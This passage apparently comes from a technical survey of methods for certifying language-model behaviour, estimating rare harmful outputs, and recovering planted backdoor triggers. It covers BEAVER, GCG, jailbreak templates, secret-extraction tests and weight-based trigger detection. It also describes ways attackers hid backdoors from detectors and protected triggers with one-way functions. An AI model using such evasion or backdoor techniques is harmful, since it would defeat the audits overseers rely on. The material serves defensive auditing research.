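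By comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues ran their output search, which fixes the prompt, on open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest is more than 7,000 times the size of the six-layer classifiers and over 500 times the size of the smallest GPT-2. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify, as VGG16 shows, but the depth and input length of large language models also suggest that they would be harder. In Shi and colleagues' Yelp experiments, the certified distance fell by 85% between one-layer and three-layer models, and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 64 layers.

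Complete checks on models of that size are possible if the region is a short list of prompts. Feng and Stiller fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorize invented 16-character secrets, then trained the models to refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts from eight choices for each of four parts, such as the role the model should play and the form of the answer, and ran every prompt with greedy decoding. Of 48 combinations of a secret and a fine-tuned model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt, and 13 of those leaked on seven prompts or fewer.

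For the other 18, the check proves that none of the 4,096 prompts produces the secret in the form that the test recognizes. It does not cover prompts with different wording, and an automated search found one that extracted one of those 18 secrets. The result also depends on how the computer runs the model. When Feng and Stiller processed the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one more combination leaked, for a total of 31. It leaked on only one prompt, which had been harmless when the model processed it alone.

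## Exhaustive search over a language model's possible answers

Branch and bound can run on full-size language models if it fixes the prompt and searches the answers the model could give. The search runs the model normally and reads the exact probability of every next token, so it needs no region-based bounds on attention or softmax. A larger model makes each run slower but doesn't make the result less precise.

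### The tree of answers

BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes a chosen test. The test can be any deterministic program that takes a complete answer and returns pass or fail.

BEAVER stores the answers it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability $\mu(s)$ that the model produces the sequence $s$. The ends of the branches form the frontier, which consists of complete answers that passed the test ($G$), complete answers that failed it ($F$), and unresolved sequences ($U$). The bounds on the probability of a passing answer are

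$$P_{\text{low}}=\sum_{s\in G}\mu(s),\qquad P_{\text{high}}=\sum_{s\in G}\mu(s)+\sum_{s\in U}\mu(s)=1-\sum_{s\in F}\mu(s).$$

The lower bound counts every unresolved sequence as a failure, and the upper bound counts it as a pass. The true probability therefore always lies between them, so the user can stop the search at any time.

At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is a complete answer, BEAVER applies the test. Otherwise, it runs the model once and adds a branch for every possible next token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. The answer ends immediately after A with probability 0.9, which passes the test, and immediately after B with probability 0.8, which fails it.

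| Run of the model | Sequence expanded | Safe | Violating | Unresolved | Bounds on a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | A | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 3 | B | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

The unresolved 0.21 consists of 0.07 in longer answers that begin with A, 0.04 in longer answers that begin with B, and 0.10 in answers that begin with C. If the user requires at least 90% safe answers, three runs are enough to prove that this prompt falls short. Sampling answers would take about six draws on average to produce the violating answer once, and each draw takes at least two runs.

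The user also sets a tolerance $\epsilon$, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved sequence has a probability above it. This keeps the search manageable because the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of them can exceed $\epsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER runs the model fewer than 32,000 times, although a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{165}$ answers.

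Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search of this kind reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs. The theorem doesn't show that BEAVER is the fastest way to find harmful answers, because its rule for choosing branches doesn't depend on what the answers contain. In practice, this seems to be only a small disadvantage. A rule that favored branches where violations had already been found needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many runs as BEAVER's and changed the number of prompts certified risky by at most two out of 300.

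### Results on models of 4 to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Every prompt combined a benchmark request with a system prompt designed to elicit a bad answer. An answer failed if it contained an email address from the leaked Enron corpus, if a code scanner found an insecure line, or if a classifier rated any prefix of it as toxic. A prompt counted as risky if the model failed more than 10% of the time, and as open if the bounds didn't settle whether it was risky. Each row of the table combines the results for all five models, for a total of 1,500 cases.

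| Task | Longest answer | Risky, BEAVER | Risky, sampling verifier | Safe, BEAVER | Open, BEAVER | Mean runs per prompt, BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 769 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 485 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | about 128 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

The sampling verifier draws complete answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on code. On email addresses it certified practically the same number with about a thirteenth of the runs. Much of the gap on toxicity is probably because BEAVER applies the toxicity test after every token and closes the whole branch at the first violation, while the sampling verifier counts only the answers it has drawn.

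Ordinary testing would also have caught these risky prompts. If a model fails more than 10% of the time, 44 samples have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. BEAVER adds a bound that doesn't depend on which answers happen to be sampled.

The bounds are also too wide to certify that failures are very rare. Even with answers this short, 46% of the code prompts remained unresolved. On the 4-billion-parameter model, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs per code prompt from 219 to 6,126, and the bounds were still 0.15 apart on average. To save memory, BEAVER also drops the least likely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. The dropped probability averaged 2.4% on code and 1.8% on toxicity, so with these settings BEAVER could not certify a failure rate below about 2% on a typical prompt.

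Longer answers are much harder to search exhaustively. If each token of the likeliest answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0008 at 32 tokens and $4\times10^{-20}$ at 200. Beyond a certain length, every answer's probability falls below any practical tolerance, so the search stops with nearly all the probability unresolved.

This is a serious limit for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and searched only the short answers that followed. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others. A certificate for one piece of reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee safety after another.

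The guarantee covers only the model's unmodified token probabilities. Many applications change these probabilities before sampling tokens, which requires a new search. Rounding also matters. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute part of a small difference between two otherwise similar experiments to probabilities that varied from run to run.

BEAVER can also support statistical claims about a set of prompts. For the email task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from 10,000 combinations of requests and adversarial system prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations are risky for each of the five models. The paper's introduction gives the 42% figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for the email task. The minimum is 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

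### Looking only for harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and average the model's internal activations over each group. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with harm. The search then prioritizes branches that are both probable and close to that direction. Whenever an answer fails the test, the tool adds that answer's probability to the bound. A poor direction makes the bound less useful but still valid, because the tool counts only answers it has found.

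In one experiment, researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about making an explosive and tested whether the answer named any of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of such an answer is at least $2.27\times10^{-14}$. The same budget allowed about 12 ordinary samples, none of which named any of the acids, so sampling gave an estimate of zero and a 95% upper limit of 0.264. The two bounds are 13 orders of magnitude apart. The lower bound shows that the harmful answer is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

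The search also found something resembling a trigger in the model's own answers. The harmful answers printed for Phi-4 begin with the odd string "IAA". According to Nazeri and colleagues, the model rarely generates this token, but when it does, harmful text follows. Because the token is so rare, ordinary sampling would almost never reveal this pattern.

Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' search and ran it with BEAVER's budget on 50 prompts per task. With Gemma-3-12B, it certified 20 prompts as risky on the toxicity task, compared with 47 for BEAVER, and 13 on the code task, compared with 18 for BEAVER. The comparison used the 10% threshold, which suits BEAVER, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

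In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) search a far smaller tree. Their tool keeps no more than the two most likely tokens at each step and stops after eight tokens, so it examines at most 256 beginnings of answers. Another language model judges which beginnings are harmful, and the tool adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They tested 100 harmful requests, first directly and then rewritten with 18 jailbreak templates. The last column gives the share of requests for which sampling produced a harmful answer under at least one template.

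| Model | Harmful greedy answers | Harmful probability in the tree, direct request | Highest harmful probability, 18 templates | Requests that sampling broke, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Checking only the greedy answer would make all four models look equally safe on direct requests, although Mistral's harmful probability is about 100 times Llama's. The score also predicts how often sampling produces harmful answers. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and the rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful answers was 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model. Choosing the highest-scoring template for each request succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times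 as often as choosing one at random.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a prompt is safe, because the tool treats everything outside the tree as unknown. If the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.9 at every step, the tree covers answers with a total probability of only 43%. The judge also sees only eight tokens, so it can only estimate whether a compliant opening would lead to harmful content. The tree is best used to decide, with little compute, which prompts deserve more testing.

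### A missing trigger and the 3/n rule

These searches can at most cover every possible answer to the prompts they are given, not every possible prompt. Suppose an analyst runs BEAVER on Khilar's backdoored model with a question about the capital of Peru but without "Quartz ledger:" in the prompt. The backdoor stays off, so BEAVER explores the answers of a model that is behaving normally. Even if it resolved every answer, the resulting certificate would be correct but would not reveal the backdoor. Repeating the search for every prompt is infeasible because there are too many possible prompts.

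The usual alternative is to sample prompts. If a fraction $p$ of prompts causes a failure, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain none is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ samples contain no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson formula gives a slightly higher bound of about $3.7/n$.

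A million clean samples therefore put an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate. If a trigger occurs in one of every ten billion prompts, that bound is 30,000 times the true rate, and the backdoored model has a 99.99% chance of passing the test. Yet a service that answers a billion prompts a day would receive the trigger about once every ten days.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

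Some methods estimate probabilities far below $3/n$ by making the rare event more common and then correcting for the change. In importance sampling, the tester draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that favors failures, instead of the ordinary distribution $p$, and weights each result by how much less likely the prompt was originally:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\mathrm{bad}(f(x))]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\mathrm{bad}(f(x))]\right].$$

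Suppose a trigger word occurs in one of a million prompts and always causes a failure. If the tester samples from a distribution $q$ that puts the word in half the prompts, about half the samples fail, and the tester weights each failure by 0.000002. The weighted average then correctly estimates the failure rate as about one in a million, and a few dozen samples are enough. But the tester would have to know the word already to choose such a good $q$.

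Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used gradients to choose $q$. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a particular token the top choice of a transformer with one, two or four layers. They selected tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion, and measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs per model and prompt distribution. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

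One of their methods changes the probability of each token in the prompt according to how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, guided by gradients, and does better on the larger models. If either method finds no prompts that cause the event, its estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu report that this is common for the rarest targets.

Wu and Hilton also tried to avoid searching for prompts by recombining internal activations. The three-ReLU network shows the idea. Only $h_1$ is active at (1, 0.5), only $h_2$ is active at (0.5, 1), and both outputs are harmless. Combining $h_1$ from the first run with $h_2$ from the second gives an output of 5, so the tester learns that a bad output is possible without running a bad input. With this method, 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion such combinations.

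The method assumes that the recombined parts vary independently. In the changed network with $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1-x_1)$, the two ReLUs are never active together, but recombination would predict bad outputs on 0.08% of inputs. Parulekar and Liu find that the method's errors on transformers are also mostly overestimates of rare events. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the method was better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

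Other work fixes the prompt and estimates the probability of a rare answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but with 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. To avoid drawing so many samples, the paper shifts the model's activations to make a less safe version, samples answers from it and reweights them. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Even harmless rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar ones.

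In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them more often. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, after accounting for training. On GPT-2, typically 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of 16 of the true value. An estimate can still be far too low if the retrained copy misses one of the ways the event can happen.

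A third approach, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one in ten prompts reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, the ninth level is an event with a probability of one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu apply this to a model's activations and measure progress by the target token's score. When over- and underestimates count about equally, their method is more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. If underestimates count much more heavily, recombination can do better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting draws activations from a fitted distribution, so an activation that produces the target may not correspond to any prompt.

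Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split on the answers instead, so they don't need access to the model's internals. Their tool turns random vectors into prompts by choosing the nearest tokens in another model's vocabulary. It keeps the prompts that produce the longest or most repetitive answers, varies them and raises the threshold for length or repetition. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to ordinary use.

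To detect a model that behaves well only during testing, Wu and Hilton suggest applying such methods to a distribution that gives every possible prompt some probability. But if the tester draws four-token prefixes uniformly from Khilar's vocabulary, the probability of drawing "Quartz ledger:" is about $1.7\times10^{-19}$, nearly ten orders of magnitude below that of the rarest events in these experiments.

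Splitting could in principle reach such a probability, but only if partly correct prompts score higher than others. Answer length provides such a signal because it can increase gradually. An exact trigger may not provide one, since near misses had little effect on Souly and colleagues' models. A prompt with three of the four tokens right may therefore score no higher than a random one.

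## Measured comparisons between solvers, gradient search and enumeration

Like multilevel splitting, gradient search works only if partly correct inputs score higher than others. Several studies have given the same image-classifier tasks to gradient search and a solver to measure how much gradient search misses. For language models, researchers have measured how often gradient search recovers a planted trigger, but not how well a solver does on the same model.

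### How the two gradient methods work

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on image classifiers. It starts at a random point within the allowed distance of an image and computes how the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x\ \leftarrow\ \operatorname{clip}\big(x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\big).$$

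The clip operation sets any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. The attack stops after a few dozen steps and can restart from another random point.

PGD has no direction to follow where the gradient is zero, as it is on most of the three-ReLU square. It can also get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. A restart helps only if it lands on a slope that leads to a higher point, and that slope may be very narrow.

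Tokens can't change by small amounts, so text needs a different method. Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023. Here the loss measures how unlikely the target output is, and the search tries to lower it. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at each trigger position. If $e$ is the current token's vector and $e'$ the vector of a possible replacement, the estimated loss after the swap is

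$$L(e')\approx L(e)+(e'-e)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_e L .$$

GCG shortlists the replacement tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each position in the trigger. It runs the model on a random batch of these swaps, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and repeats. A 20-token trigger and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow a million single swaps, of which GCG tests perhaps a few hundred per step.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is usually a large one. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, the loss is $e(2-e)$ and the current token is at 0, where the slope is 2. For a token at −0.5, the estimated loss is −1 and the true loss is −1.25. For a token at 3, the estimated loss is 6 and the true loss is −3. The token at 3 is better but ranks last, so GCG never runs the model on it.

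If a trigger works only as a complete phrase, even running the model on all million swaps wouldn't show which one to make.

### Solvers against PGD

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD with an exact mixed-integer solver. The solver had 1,200 seconds per image on a machine with eight CPUs. The last row of the table covers small color photographs, and the other rows cover images of handwritten digits. The table leaves out images that the network misclassified before any change. The "found" and "open" columns are shares of all test images, and "missed" is the share of the solver's finds that PGD did not find.

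| Network | ReLUs | Allowed change per pixel | Found by PGD | Found by solver | Missed by PGD | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 2.22% | 2.49% | 11% | 0% |
| Small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.2 | 5.31% | 6.45% | 18% | 0% |
| Small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.30% | 14.39% | 21% | 0% |
| Small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.4 | 13.09% | 22.85% | 43% | 0% |
| Large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.3 | 8.54% | 12.96% | 34% | 0.07% |
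| One hidden layer | 500 | 0.1 | 7.33% | 10.18% | 28% | 16.45% |
| Residual, photographs | 107,496 | 8/255 | 3.59% | 4.36% | 18% | 0.31% |

The solver also found a counterexample for every image on which PGD succeeded. PGD was most likely to fail on images whose nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the allowed region. The comparison did not give the two methods equal computing time, and PGD needs far less than 1,200 seconds, so more restarts might have found some of the counterexamples it missed.

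The solver could handle these networks because few of their ReLUs could switch within the region. In the large convolutional network at a change of 0.1, only about 312 of 48,064 could. Training also affects this number. Of two small convolutional networks with the same architecture, one trained on PGD's own attacks had 546 undecided ReLUs on average, and one trained to have tight bounds had 121. The solver took 136 seconds per image on the first and 3.5 on the second.

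*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a verifier's bounds to guide PGD. Its interval attack computes linear bounds on the output over a small region around the current input and moves along the slope of those bounds. After several such moves, it switches to ordinary PGD.

The three-ReLU network shows why this can help. Over the whole square, the linear upper bound on its output is $2.5(x_1+x_2)$, which slopes toward the bad corner even where the true gradient is zero. But the region must be large enough to include the bend. Wang and colleagues limit it to about half the allowed distance because larger regions give looser bounds. With a region of that size around the center of this square, the slope would still be zero.

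The comparison used three digit classifiers, all trained to resist PGD, and 1,024 images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3. PGD and CW are both gradient attacks.

| Network | Hidden units | PGD | CW | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 1,024 | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers | 10,240 | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional | 38,656 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

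All the attacks had equal time on the first two networks. The interval attack's 20 steps took 54 seconds on the first and 467 on the second, enough time for PGD and CW to make about 7,200 and 42,000 steps. Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD, but for the second network that average uses the 38% improvement over CW. Using the 29% improvement over PGD instead lowers the average to about 45%.

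They also chose two images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. With 100,000 random starts, PGD still failed on both, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000. Madry and colleagues had taken the similar results of many PGD restarts as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. These two images show that similar results can all be far from the worst case.

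BaB-Attack, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses branch and bound to search over activation patterns, starting from points supplied by attacks that need little compute. It found counterexamples on hard cases where attacks that search over pixels had failed, and it was more efficient than a general mixed-integer solver.

SuperSimple's results in the 2026 verification competition suggest a smaller gap on typical tasks. The number of counterexamples it found was most of the winner's total, even though, according to Ladner and colleagues, it ran without a GPU and the winner ran on an equally priced machine with one.

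### Training a network to defeat gradient search

Typical tasks may be too easy a test, because someone who plants a bad input can also train the network to hide it. Zhou and colleagues did this to build the networks in SoundnessBench. They trained each network to misclassify a chosen point, but only until the wrong label led by a small margin, because a large lead made the point easier for attacks to find. They also ran gradient attacks during training and taught the network to correctly classify the points those attacks reached. Training on only the newest attack points tended to undo earlier corrections, so they kept the points from several recent rounds.

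α,β-CROWN's success on a similar benchmark in the 2025 competition is the best recent evidence that a solver can find planted inputs that are hard for gradient search. It is still limited evidence, since the 2025 competition report describes only some of the tasks as designed to resist PGD. Each counterexample is also tied to one input, unlike a universal trigger.

### Planted triggers and accidental ones

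The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested trigger recovery on language models. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had two GPU-days to find triggers for the other 80. Maloyan and colleagues report results for the model with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Method | Similarity to the planted triggers | Similarity of the output to the target |
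|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' method | 0.131 | 0.03 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not reported |

The first score, which the competition calls recall, measures shared word sequences, so a value of 0.167 doesn't mean the winners recovered a sixth of the triggers. Random sentences scored about the same, but the winning strings almost always forced the target output. The gap between the two GCG rows also shows how much the results depend on the implementation.

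The winners found strings that forced the target, but most were not the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues found that a planted trigger was often not a local optimum, because the search could easily alter it into a string that forced the target more strongly. None of the objectives they tried singled out the planted strings. An exact solver with the same objective would have the same problem, since it could return any string that forces the target.

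One team did find a trace left by planting the triggers. Its search for one target finished much faster when it started from the known trigger of another, even if the two had nothing in common. An auditor of a suspicious model would rarely have a known trigger to start from.

Maloyan (2026) returns to these results in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* and suggests, without measuring it, that the gap between forcing a target and recovering its trigger grows with model size. A later competition, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), uses the same two scores for models that write code. Entrants receive the malicious code that each trigger should produce and look for triggers of at most ten tokens.

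A substitute trigger is good enough for some purposes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the planted trigger also cause harmful answers in backdoored models. An auditor who finds such a word has therefore found real misbehavior, though not necessarily a planted backdoor.

*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) searches four ordinary chat models for accidental triggers, which are 100-token strings that make the model start a harmful answer with no request in the prompt. The search uses no gradients. It starts from 100 exclamation marks, and at each step it tries five random tokens at one position and keeps the best if it makes the target opening of the answer more likely. It runs up to 100,000 model evaluations for each of 50 targets.

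| Model | Successful targets | Mean evaluations when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

These rates are somewhat inflated because another language model judged the answers throughout the search and only the best one counted. Still, Llama 2 has about $10^{450}$ possible strings of this length, so a search of this size can succeed only if there are very many solutions and partial progress raises the score. Rando and Vaiter leave the comparison with GCG to future work.

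### Would trying every token have worked?

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested how well search methods recover short triggers in *ContextBench*. They trained versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained the password "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They compared GCG with evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which adds a penalty for unnatural text and keeps several candidates with different penalties. Both methods searched for prompts that would maximize the probability of wrong answers.

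| Password | GCG | EPO |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Two tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Three tokens | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are out of about 50 generated prefixes per method, so they represent one to three successes, too few to show that EPO is better. If each search had an independent 5.1% chance of finding the one-token password, repeating it 50 times would raise the chance to 93%.

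Enumeration would have been certain to find the one-token password. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so at 10,000 runs a second, trying every token would take 26 seconds on one question or 43 minutes on 100 questions. A gradient search that runs the model 500 times per step reaches the same number of runs as the one-question enumeration after 512 steps. Finding the two-token password by enumeration would take up to 76 days on one question, though an auditor could divide the work among many machines. Three tokens would take about 53,000 years. Graham and colleagues did not use enumeration as a baseline.

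An auditor who tries every token still has to recognize the misbehavior when it appears. For these models, the auditor has to know to check for wrong answers and ask questions that the model normally gets right. The auditor needs several questions because an odd token can spoil one answer by accident. For Khilar's backdoor, the questions would also have to suggest a wrong answer for the model to agree with. Without a guess about the behavior, the auditor could look for the tokens that change the answers most, but many harmless tokens, such as the name of a language, would also rank high.

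Broad triggers were also difficult for gradient search. One model with 9 billion parameters answered wrongly when the prompt suggested an audit, and neither EPO nor GCG produced a prefix resembling its triggers. Another model reacted to news headlines from after its training data ended. EPO's prefixes scored 1.1 out of 10 for how well they matched such headlines, and GCG's scored 0.

The audit result depended heavily on the objective EPO maximized. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to recognize the audit condition. When EPO maximized the probe's score instead of the probability of wrong answers, its prefixes caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

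### Letting the model reveal its training data

Language models memorize some of their training text, which may include the poisoned examples. Microsoft's 2026 scanner Trigger in the Haystack prompts a suspect model to reproduce memorized text and looks for recurring fragments. It then ranks the fragments by how they affect the model's attention and output. This avoids searching all token sequences and doesn't require knowing the target behavior.

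*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For backdoors that cause the model to write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

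*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the scanner separately. On one public backdoored model, it ranked the true trigger first and extracted it under 288 of 510 settings. It extracted nothing from two other models, although their triggers worked every time. The developers of those two models had computed the training loss only on the answers, so the models had probably never learned to write the prompts that contained the triggers. The scanner also flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole task and which therefore had no trigger phrase to find.

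This approach is poorly suited to finding semantic triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 free generations from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title and wouldn't have activated the behavior.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar recovers trigger words without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the original model from which someone trained the suspect, and at least six clean models trained from the same original. It subtracts one clean model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference $\Delta W$ acts on each token:

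$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)} .$$

Here $x_k$ is the vector that token $k$ produces at a given layer of the original model, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and spread of the same measurement between pairs of clean models. The correction is needed because training amplifies many of the same tokens with or without a backdoor. The uncorrected scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method takes each token's highest $z$ over several layers and reports the top-ranked word or word piece of at least three letters.

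For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which has about 355 million parameters. The table also shows what happened when the attacker tried to avoid detection.

| Attacker | Trigger token recovered |
|---|---|
| Takes no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
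| Leaves layers 0–5 out of the poisoning, then trains them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Leaves layers 0–12 out of the poisoning, then fills them with other changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trains against the method's own score | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

The last attacker's backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't fall. Filling the layers with random noise didn't harm the backdoor or accuracy either, but copying changes from a clean model destroyed the backdoor in four of eight cases. The method therefore works well against an attacker who doesn't know about it but offers little protection against one who does.

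The other conditions are narrow as well. All the backdoors involved the same artificial task, 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and training left the token vectors fixed. The largest model had about 500 million parameters. Khilar reports its results separately because the model learned the task poorly, though the method recovered the trigger in all six of its ordinary backdoors.

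A single recovered token can make enumeration practical if the auditor also guesses how the phrase ends. If the auditor knows "ledger" but not its position, searching for the other three tokens still takes about 1,500 years on one prompt. If the auditor also guesses that the phrase ends in "ledger:", searching for the remaining two takes less than three days. The auditor can also block the trigger without knowing the full phrase. In six of Khilar's development models, deleting the recovered token from prompts lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average.

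### Comparisons that are still missing

No published test appears to compare a solver with gradient search on the same transformer, with a planted trigger and equal computing time. SoundnessBench comes close, since some of its networks are small vision transformers, but it leaves out the counterexamples that gradient attacks could find, so it can't show how often each method succeeds where the other fails. PyCT's test on transformers did not include gradient search.

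The trigger-recovery studies leave other gaps. Khilar did not test the same backdoors with any method that executes the model, so nobody knows whether Microsoft's scanner or GCG would also have found "ledger". The competition on 1,000 planted triggers produced no solver results.

A small experiment could fill the main gap. A three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens has a billion candidates. At 10,000 runs a second, enumeration can test them all on one prompt in about 28 hours. This would give a complete list of working triggers, including accidental ones, against which to check the results of the solver and gradient search. The experiment should also include clean models, where a solver might prove that no trigger exists, which gradient search cannot do.

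## Triggers protected by computations that are hard to invert

The trigger-recovery studies dealt with triggers trained into a network. Someone who builds a network by hand can protect a trigger much better by having the network scramble its input and compare only the result with a stored value. The trigger then doesn't appear in any of the weights, so publishing them doesn't directly reveal it.

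A solver needed only one query in the earlier example, $7x+3=2026$, because it could work backward through the arithmetic. A one-way function prevents this. Anyone can compute $f(x)$ quickly from $x$, but given only $f(x)$ for a randomly chosen $x$, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers rely on candidates that have withstood decades of attacks.

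One-way functions are a worse problem for a verifier than NP-completeness, which means only that some networks are hard to verify. With a one-way function $f$, an attacker can generate hard cases at will. The attacker chooses a trigger, computes $f$ of it and stores the result, so everyone else has to search for a trigger the attacker already knows.

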